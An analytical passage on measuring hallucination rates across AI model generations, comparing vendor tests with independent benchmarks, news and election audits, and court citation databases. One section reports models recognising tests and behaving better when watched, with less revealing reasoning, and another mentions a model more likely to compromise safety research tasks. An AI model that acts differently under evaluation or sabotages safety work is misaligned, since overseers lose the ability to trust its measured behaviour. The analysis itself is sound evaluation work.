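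By the same arithmetic, treating the two sets of answers as independent, OpenAI would need about 725 answers per model for the fall from 8.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2's results to exceed the margin of error, and about 17,000 for the fall from 12.7% to 12.0% without search. OpenAI doesn't give the number of answers, but Lyubimova writes of thousands of prompts. On that basis, the first improvement is probably real, but the one without search may not be.

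Repeated attempts at the same questions are no substitute for more questions. For some of its capability tests, OpenAI calculates confidence intervals by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, which can make the intervals too narrow, according to the GPT-5.2 card. For example, if a test has 100 questions with ten attempts at each, and half the questions have a 5% chance of an error while the other half have a 45% chance, resampling only the attempts gives a margin of about 2.4 percentage points. The margin rises to about 4.6 points if it also accounts for how much the difficulty of another 100 questions might differ.

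Comparing models on more measures also makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. If two equally good models are compared in five subject areas, and the results are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one area will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. A developer that mentions only that area in the text can mislead readers without being dishonest.

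### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI looked for signs of this awareness in Astra's written reasoning during about 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on real tasks from OpenAI's own staff. It found them in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.76% of the original runs. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, used its own artificial scenarios and found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those scenarios weren't substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

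OpenAI suggests treating such tests much like contaminated ones. The effect on a comparison could be large. For example, a model might normally err on 10% of prompts but on only 2% of those it recognises as tests, because it checks more carefully or abstains. If it recognises 3% of the prompts in a test, its measured error rate is 9.8%. If its successor behaves identically but recognises half of them, the rate is 6%. The measured rate would fall by nearly 40%, while the error rate in ordinary use would stay at 10%.

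Recognising that it is being tested can't give a model knowledge it lacks, so the share of correct answers on a closed-book test should be fairly unaffected. Rates of abstention and honest reporting are more likely to change, since a model can answer more cautiously when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo measured how often models recognised tests of misbehaviour, and those rates may not apply to factual questions.

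OpenAI tried to correct for the problem by discarding the coding tasks on which either model showed signs of recognition. On the remaining tasks, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all the tasks. So recognition that the models put into words doesn't seem to explain the improvement, but this check would miss any that they left unstated. The same card reports that Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

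### The case for internal tests

Developers supplement public benchmarks with private prompts, which are less likely to leak into training data. Prompts from real conversations also cover what people ask about better than trivia does, and they should look less like a test.

Unlike outsiders, developers can also run an old model beside a new one after customers have lost access to it, and they can compare test results with live use. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On fixed test conversations, the fast model's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early live trials, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, so the test predicted the change quite well.

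Results from tests and from real use sometimes disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on a simulated test about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during trials with users. GPT-5.2 was much more likely than GPT-5.1 to answer questions about missing images, yet OpenAI's monitors flagged deception, a category that includes fabricated facts and citations, in 1.6% of its traffic before release, down from 7.7%. An outsider who had only the missing-image results would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was worse.

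These are strong reasons to run internal tests. They aren't reasons to publish so little about them.

### What reviewers found, and what developers could disclose

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or very large computing budgets, and others on configurations that the public API doesn't offer. When Simula published its summary, outsiders couldn't test the two models at all, because Anthropic had shut them down to comply with a US export control directive.

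Simula found similar limits in the other companies' cards, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than they did about contamination and how its models compare with competitors'. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contaminated training data. Simula also objected to the reassuring headline under which the card reported that, in one outside test, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula reviewed documentation in general rather than hallucination tests in particular, but readers of those tests face the same difficulties.

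Developers have already published some of the missing information, but not consistently. The GPT-5 card includes the exact grader instructions for its LongFact and FActScore tests. The Astra card opens with a dated list of changes, one of which corrects Astra's HealthBench scores after a misconfiguration. Astra's launch post had no such list when the hallucination rates in it changed and then changed back. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are normal, but companies should report what changed in the assessment when they revise a number.

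The most useful addition to a comparison between generations would be four counts: the number of prompts that both models failed, that only the old one failed, that only the new one failed, and that neither failed. Readers could then work out both error rates and the margin of error on the difference without learning anything about the prompts. The developer would also need to give each model's exact version, reasoning effort, tools and standing instructions, and say whose failures it used to select the prompts. Whenever it changed the test or the grader, it could publish one older model's score on both versions. Publishing such a comparison in December 2025 would have explained how gpt-5-thinking went from 4.5% to 1.1%.

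## What independent tests of the same models find

People outside OpenAI cannot check the claim counts behind gpt-5-thinking's two error rates, but they can buy access to most released models and test them with their own questions, using the same prompts and grader for every company. Artificial Analysis has done this since November 2025 with AA-Omniscience, its closed-book test of short factual questions.

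The AA hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of the model's answers were false. The rate is hard to interpret without also knowing the model's accuracy.

### Knowledge and guessing up to April 2026

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's first results, at 28%, less than a third of the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. But The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and Haiku wasn't one of them. With a rate of 28% and a net score of zero or less, Haiku can't have answered more than 22% of the questions correctly.

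Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 14 points above the previous best model, Grok 4, and the highest net score, 13. But *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports an AA hallucination rate of 88% for it. These figures imply that it answered about 54% of the questions correctly and 41% wrongly, and rarely abstained.

Google's next model guessed far less. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 38 points lower, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported, while its accuracy was practically the same. In March 2026 Artificial Analysis listed 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% of all questions to about 22% with no gain in knowledge. (The same list gives Claude 4.1 Opus a rate of 0%, against 48% four months earlier. By the earlier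 figures that model had answered nearly a third of the questions wrongly, so the zero is probably a data error.)

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The accuracy figures and rates below come mostly from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), and the net scores come from Jackson and colleagues' results page. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other figures.

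| Model | Reasoning effort | Right | AA hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Not stated | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | max | 46% | 36% | 20% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly but had the lowest net score of the three. If it had guessed at Opus 4.7's lower rate on questions it couldn't answer correctly, it would have been wrong on about 15% of the test instead of 37%.

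### How GPT-5.5 could score 86% and still make fewer errors

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. This result is compatible with Artificial Analysis's, although the two appear to conflict.

First, the results are for different variants of GPT-5.5. One is for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model, and the 86% hallucination rate is for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis also tested GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, which is probably the closest match to Instant, but did not include a hallucination rate for that run in its article.

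The prompts differ too. OpenAI used questions about medicine, law and finance, and counted the false claims in the answers. In such answers a model can leave out details it is unsure of, while AA-Omniscience asks for specific details. ChatGPT can also search the web, and if OpenAI's test allowed that, it measured accuracy with web access, which a closed-book test doesn't measure.

OpenAI's figure is a reduction relative to an older model, while the 86% is the newer model's own rate. If the older model made an average of 2 false claims per 20-claim answer and the newer one made 0.95, that would be a 52.5% reduction. The same newer model could answer 57 of 100 obscure questions correctly, guess wrongly on 37 and abstain on 6. Its AA hallucination rate would then be 86%, because it guessed wrongly on 37 of the 43 questions it didn't answer correctly.

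It is fairer to compare Artificial Analysis's own results for two generations. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, both at xhigh effort, the net score rose by 14 points, from about 6 to 20. Artificial Analysis attributes this largely to knowledge, with "a modest improvement in hallucination". If GPT-5.4's hallucination rate was between 86% and 100%, its net score implies that it answered 43% to 47% of the questions wrongly. GPT-5.5 answered 37% wrongly, which is 15% to 21% lower. So OpenAI and Artificial Analysis both found fewer errors, though OpenAI's reduction was much larger and applied to a different variant.

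A company that used the reasoning version of GPT-5.5 through the API, without search, to answer obscure questions would have seen an improvement closer to a fifth than a half, so the 52.5% figure does not apply to GPT-5.5 in general.

### GPT-6 Astra

The next large change came in September 2026. At maximum effort, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and accuracy rose by 4 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The article doesn't give the accuracy itself, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed a net score of 44 for Astra at high effort. If Astra scored about the same at maximum effort, it answered about 63% of the questions correctly and 19% wrongly, compared with 59% and 38% for Sol.

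On those estimates, the share of wrong answers fell by 19 percentage points from Sol to Astra. If Astra had guessed as readily as Sol, it would have answered 34% of the questions wrong, so about 15 of the 19 points came from guessing less. Claude Fable 5.1 reached nearly the same net score, 43, by knowing more and guessing more than Astra. At maximum effort, it got 67% of the questions right and 24% wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to about 73% of the questions it didn't get right.

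### A harder set of questions

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the 6,000-question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

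Removing easy questions can lower a model's accuracy and net score without changing its AA hallucination rate. For example, a model might answer 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly, get 1,200 wrong and abstain on 1,200. If the tester removes 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly, its accuracy falls from 60% to 40% and its net score from 40 to 10. Its AA hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate is calculated only from questions the model didn't answer correctly. The new and corrected questions can still change the rate, so GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November don't show that the newer model guesses more.

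Artificial Analysis handled the change to its benchmark better than developers usually do. Its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, charts models' scores on both versions and explains that most scores fell because the questions changed.

The table shows results from late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis reported the rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Fable 5.2's rate is calculated from its accuracy and its net score of 67.

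| Model | Reasoning effort | Right | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | 79% | About 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | At most 77% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | At most 76% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | At most 68% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | At most 66% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | At most 66% | 4% |

The upper limits follow from the rankings, where Fable 5.2 holds the top three places at different effort settings. The third-place setting has a net score of 64 and an accuracy of 77%, so no other model can exceed either figure. A model with accuracy *c* and AA hallucination rate *h* has a net score of *c* − *h*(1 − *c*), so *c* can be at most (0.64 + *h*)/(1 + *h*), plus a little for rounding. This assumes that the October figures also come from version 1.1.

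Out of 100 such questions, Fable 5.2 answers about 79 correctly and 12 incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort answers at most 68 correctly, and if it gets that many right, it gets between 3 and 4 wrong. In that case, only about 56% of Fable's extra answers would be right. They may still be useful to people who can check them quickly, but Carbon would be better for anyone who will act on an answer without checking it.

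Carbon's two rows show a rate nearly three times as high at high effort as at medium, a larger difference than many between generations. Willison (2026) notes that Carbon offers only low, medium and high effort, so "high" is its top setting, like "max" for Astra and Opus 5.5.

The hallucination rate is also based on fewer questions as models learn more, because it covers only those a model fails to answer correctly. For Fable 5.2, that was about 630 of the 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis asks each question once, so Fable's rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. The gap between Fable's 57% and Astra's 59% could easily be due to chance.

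Artificial Analysis includes both measures in its overall Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. A model as knowledgeable as Fable 5.2 can therefore score lower after learning more, even if it makes no new errors. If it learns the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it used to decline, its accuracy rises from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its AA hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%, because the same wrong answers are now a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. This subtracts 0.14 points, for a net loss of 0.04. If it had instead learned the answers to questions it used to get wrong, both parts of the score would have risen.

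### Faithfulness to documents

Vectara has run the best-known independent leaderboard for closed-domain hallucination since November 2023. Each model must summarise the same documents using only the text supplied, and a classifier decides whether the document supports the summary. Vectara trained the classifier itself and has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells document-search software and tools for detecting hallucinations, but it has released a version of the classifier that others can run.

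For two years Vectara's summarization test used about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and the best models reached error rates of around 1%. Reasoning didn't reliably lower error rates. In early 2025 Vectara found unsupported content in 14.3% of summaries by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, compared with 3.9% for V3, DeepSeek's model without reasoning.

In November 2025 Vectara switched to a set of more than 7,700 articles, many of them much longer, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Hallucination rates rose sharply. GPT-5's rate went from about 1.4% on the old documents to above 10% on the new ones, and the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were also above 10%. The old test had become too easy to tell the models apart, and the rates rose because the new one was harder, not because the models had become worse.

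The poor results for reasoning models are consistent with Google's own finding that Gemini 3 Pro was less faithful to documents than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that reasons at length about an article may add more outside knowledge or inferences to its summary, and a strict summary test penalises both. But there could be simpler explanations, such as longer summaries with more room for error, and the leaderboard results can't show which is right.

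A summary test also gives a model no credit for being useful. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test from Artificial Analysis, measures both usefulness and hallucination. Artificial Analysis built the current version with Harvey, whose 120 private tasks cover 24 areas of legal practice. An AI agent prepares legal documents, and three judging models check them against a list of requirements and the source files. Work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Checking for both avoids rewarding a model for saying very little, but the final score doesn't show whether a failed task was incomplete or contained something made up.

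### Two academic benchmarks

Most of the tests so far ask for one reply at a time. *HalluHard* (2026) consists of 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, so a model can build on a mistake it made in an earlier reply. The benchmark checks each claim's reference and content, and counts the claim as a hallucination if either check fails. Citing a court ruling that doesn't exist would fail the reference check, while citing a real ruling that doesn't support the claim would fail the content check.

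Claude Opus 4.5, then among the strongest models, hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and in about 60% without it. Search roughly halved the rate, a much bigger effect than moving from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 had, but it left many errors that a model could have caught by reading its sources properly. The researchers chose hard questions, so these rates are no better than OpenAI's as estimates of hallucination in ordinary use. Opus 4.5 has also had several successors.

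*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds whose true state the researchers know, which avoids disputes about facts. One part uses grids that a program describes in text. Its hard subset consists of the 12 combinations of level and text format on which at least five models had hallucination rates of 20% or more.

| Model | Average hallucination rate on the hard subset |
|---|---|
| o3 | 15.5% |
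| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning | 19.5% |

GPT-5.5 came out a year after o3, which stood out for its high hallucination rates in OpenAI's own tests, but it did no better on average here. Results differed widely between combinations. GPT-5.5 had the lower rate on five of the 12, o3 had the lower rate on another five, and they tied on two. On one combination, o3 hallucinated 13.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 37.5%. The study also chose combinations that many models failed, which works against whichever generation of models was most common in it. Still, the results are some evidence that improvements on factual questions don't carry over to keeping track of a described situation.

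### Where inside and outside tests agree

| Change of model | Developer's finding | Artificial Analysis's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 35% fewer errors when answering from memory | Accuracy up by at least 14 points, but a rate still close to 90% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Slightly fewer errors on user-flagged conversations | Rate up from 86% to 92%, with accuracy probably up by about 2 points |
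| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Internal hallucination benchmark down from 12.2% to 4.2% | Rate down from 92% to 51%, with accuracy up by 4 points |

The internal and independent results agree most clearly for Astra. OpenAI used private prompts and Artificial Analysis used its own short questions, and both found a large improvement over Sol. A flaw in OpenAI's test probably wouldn't explain both results. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the estimated share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell by about half, while OpenAI's figure fell by two thirds.

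The outside test supports Google's finding for Gemini 3 Pro. It also shows that the model gave fewer wrong answers because it knew more, while remaining just as likely to guess when it didn't know. A measure of errors alone would not show this. Google then reduced the guessing in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol agree less well. In Artificial Analysis's test, the estimated error rates were 37% for GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort and 38% for Sol at max. Artificial Analysis therefore found no improvement, while OpenAI found a slight one. OpenAI's much stronger result was that Sol repeated flagged errors less often, which a test with entirely different questions wouldn't detect.

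Test results are therefore most likely to agree on the direction of change when the change is large and affects how often a model guesses. When the change is small, which model looks better can depend on the prompts and effort setting.

### What outsiders can't test, and the problems they share

Independent testers can't sample private conversations between users and a chatbot, so they have no equivalent of OpenAI's user-flagged set or its prompts representative of ChatGPT use. They have to invent questions or take them from public material. They also can't test a model until its developer releases it or gives them early access, as OpenAI did for Artificial Analysis with GPT-5.5. Testing through an API may also bypass the standing instructions and search tools in the finished product.

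Like developers, Artificial Analysis relies on language models for much of its testing. A language-model agent wrote the original AA-Omniscience questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers to version 1.1, including those from OpenAI's own models. The grader is probably quite accurate, because comparing a short answer with a reference is easier than checking a long one against the web. Faulty reference answers are a greater concern now that the most cautious models make so few errors. If Gemini 4 Argon answered 66% of the 3,000 questions correctly, a rate of 4% means only about 40 wrong answers, and faulty references for 30 questions, 1% of the test, could account for most of them.

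Published questions can also enter training data, and developers can tune models to well-known tests, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared the scores of 86 models on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. This shows that the public questions are representative of the private ones. It is a weaker test for contamination, because a model released before the new public questions couldn't have learned from them unless they had leaked earlier. Repeating the comparison with models trained in 2027 would be a better test.

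Anthropic reported a net score of 57 for Claude Mythos 5.1 on the old public questions, while Artificial Analysis measured 43 on the full set for Claude Fable 5.1, which shares a system card with Mythos. Memorised answers could account for part of the gap. So could differences between the two models, the effort settings and the graders, or the "fallback" option that Artificial Analysis used with Fable, which presumably passes some requests to another model. Anthropic could narrow down the causes by running both models on the public questions with identical settings.

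Even unpublished questions aren't completely secret, because testing a model through a company's API sends them to that company. OpenAI also receives the reference answers, because its model grades the responses. Any other developer that kept the questions could find the answers itself. Outside testers have to trust developers not to train on this material.

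## Errors found in real use

Independent benchmarks mostly test models through an API, but most people use finished products. To find out how often these products mislead people, broadcasters and researchers have asked the products everyday questions or searched published documents for made-up material.

### News answers, checked twice

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, using common questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" Journalists then judged about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025).

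The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers, but that figure covers more than hallucinations. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. The Sofia Globe's *Study* gives 20% for major accuracy problems, which include both invented details and outdated information. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

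The study used the same criteria as research the BBC published in February 2025, so the two come close to comparing generations of finished products. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the new study, since the figure for all broadcasters was 45%. A relative fall of 27% in eight months is encouraging, but the companies may have changed their search tools as well as their models, and better sourcing would lower the figure even if the assistants made up just as much. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a third round.

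Another repeated audit found the opposite trend. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they gave false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The rate could rise like this if chatbots began answering difficult questions they used to decline, even if their knowledge had not worsened, as happened with OpenAI's o3 on questions about people.

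### Outdated and invented answers about voting

Outdated answers and invented ones need different remedies, so it helps to count them separately. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) did this in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group. In June 2026 they asked six models 15 voter questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search turned on. Analysts compared the models' answers with full answers that researchers had already written from official sources.

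| Verdict | Share of English answers |
|---|---|
| Accurate, specific and complete | 71% |
| Correct but incomplete or unclear | 16% |
| Outdated | 6% |
| Inaccurate for another reason | 6% |

Answers that contradicted the official rules include those with invented requirements, deadlines or contacts, but also those with other errors, so at most 6% of the answers contained such an invention. An outdated answer might give the deadline for the previous election. If outdated answers also count as hallucinations, as they would under OpenAI's 2023 definition, the rate is 12%.

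DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated information in 20% of its English answers. It could search the web, so better use of search might prevent many of these errors. Across all the models, 18% of Spanish answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 12% of English answers. A developer that tested only in English would miss this difference.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English answers accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.5 had guessed readily in Artificial Analysis's closed-book test, but guessing seems to matter much less when a model can look up the answer. With 150 English answers per model, chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's 25-point lead over Sonnet, but it could explain its five-point lead over Gemini 3.5 Flash.

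De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes to election rules or a history of disputes, so the error rates they found probably exceed the national average. They also reached five of the six models through an API, which may bypass safeguards in the consumer products.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports a much better result from two rounds of tests. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of answers from Google's AI summaries and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error, while in January and February 2026 none did. But the second round covered three states instead of six and used a longer list of questions. Google had also begun to replace its written summaries with bare lists of links, which make no factual claims that could be wrong. These lists accounted for at least 79 of the 402 answers in the second round.

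Even setting aside those 79 answers, finding no errors in the remaining 323 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.9%. The count of zero errors also excludes omissions. When researchers asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) described a third study, in which Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. Published error rates from the first half of 2026 therefore ranged from 0% to 36%. Differences in the questions probably explain much of that range, since the date of a general election is easier to find than a state's newly amended identification rules. None of the three studies used a random sample of voters' questions.

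### Google's AI Overviews before and after a new model

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, offer a more direct comparison between generations. The start-up Oumi tested them for the New York Times when they ran on Gemini 2 and again on Gemini 3. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) says the test used the questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's public set. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and the last is calculated from them.

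| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and supported | 54% | 40% |

The error rate fell from 15% to 9%, but users were less likely to be able to confirm an answer by following its links, a decline that a test of accuracy alone would miss. States United's report mistakes the 37% and 56% figures for error rates. Google told the newspaper that the study has "serious holes".

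beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes a New York Times estimate that Google's AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and applying the 9% error rate on SimpleQA to all of them gives about 51 million errors an hour. The true number could be far lower, because OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions for being difficult for models, while many people use Google just to find a website.

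The total number of errors depends on use as well as accuracy. Suppose a product gives 100 million answers and 4% are wrong, for a total of 4 million errors. If its successor gives 300 million answers and only 2% are wrong, the total rises to 6 million. The total increases whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

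Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It generally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By May 2026 it had 1,455. The latest total, reported on November 23 in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), is 2,334.

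Although the database's total keeps growing, the number of new cases per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but the recent figures may be incomplete. The database has grown by 1,644 cases since mid-December 2025, while the quarterly counts for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390. If Charlotin assigns cases to quarters by the date of the decision, most of the other 254 must be older cases that he found later. The third-quarter count will probably grow in the same way.

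Neither a rise nor a fall shows directly whether models have improved. The number of recorded cases depends on:

- how many filings people draft with AI
- how often the model invents something in them
- how often the person who files the document misses the error
- how often a court notices it and Charlotin finds the decision

Suppose AI-drafted filings triple, models invent citations half as often, and courts notice twice as large a share of the invented citations. Recorded cases of invented citations would triple even though the models had improved. The count could also fall without any improvement in the models if lawyers checked their citations more carefully.

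In a survey cited by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Error detection is also improving. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave a GPT-5 agent 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, many with planted errors. The agent caught every citation to a non-existent case, but only 18% of the wrong page references, because free databases often lack official page numbers.

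The records rarely identify the model. Charlotin's entries often list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and even "ChatGPT" could refer to any of a dozen models. Lee (2026) warns that inclusion in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* doesn't establish that anyone used AI. Courts also take time to reach decisions, so a ruling from late 2026 may concern a document written with a 2025 model.

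### The same professional task, model after model

Liu and colleagues avoided these problems by giving the same set of about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. They checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations against two legal databases. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant increase. In OpenAI's own tests, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 had also done slightly worse than its predecessor.

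The models produced about ten citations per draft on average. At an error rate of 6.57% per citation, about half of GPT-5.1's ten-citation drafts would contain at least one bad citation if errors were independent. The share would be lower if errors clustered in a few drafts. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, which raises the share of documents with an error.

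These results matter for the court database because most of its cases, as Hicks notes, involve people without lawyers, who are more likely to rely on free tools. Paying for specialised software doesn't remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems with document search, although those systems may have improved since.

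Evidence from scientific writing is mixed too. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and concluded that improvement depends on the provider. When researchers didn't ask for references, the models gave no formal citations in 3,030 replies. The rate of invented citations in ordinary use therefore depends partly on how often people ask for references, and it could change even if the model doesn't.

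Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many invented references reach the scientific literature. They searched large scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some titles went unmatched even before ChatGPT, because of formatting problems or obscure sources, so they counted only the excess over that earlier rate. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint site, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

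Unlike the court database, this study gives a rate: the share of all references that are invented. Because the total includes references that authors found without AI, the rate rises as more authors use AI, even if the models stay the same. It also leaves out invented references that authors caught before posting a paper. Later checks seem to remove few of the rest. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, about 85% of the invented references remained in the journal version.

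### What a production error rate would need

A production error rate is the share of a product's everyday answers that are wrong. To estimate it, a developer would have to draw a random sample from all conversations, including easy ones. If 2% of answers contain a serious error, about 3,000 independent answers would be enough to measure that rate to within half a percentage point. Showing that the next model's rate was lower, at 1.5%, would take about 5,300 answers from each model.

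Privacy makes it hard to sample conversations at random. The developer would need to remove identifying details before anyone read the conversations, and to exclude users who don't share their data. If hospitals and law firms opt out more often than students do, the sample will miss many of the conversations in which errors are most serious. The developer could ask some business customers to check their own samples and report only the totals.

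People with relevant expertise would then have to check the answers, as the journalists did for the EBU and BBC, preferably without knowing which model produced them. They would also need to define an error the same way for each release, because the definition can greatly change the error rate. For the English answers about voting, the rate is 6%, 12% or 29%, depending on whether outdated and incomplete answers count as errors.

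The developer should also assess how much harm errors do. A wrong polling date could keep someone from voting, while an invented court case does little damage if a lawyer spots it before filing. Reviewers could grade how serious each error would be if the user believed it. The developer would need a follow-up survey to find out whether the user did believe it.

No developer appears to have published a rate that meets all these conditions. OpenAI has come closest, with its 2025 test of GPT-5 on representative ChatGPT prompts and its later simulation of deployment. But the test relied mainly on a model to grade replies, the simulation didn't check replies against outside sources, and neither measured how often people acted on a wrong answer.
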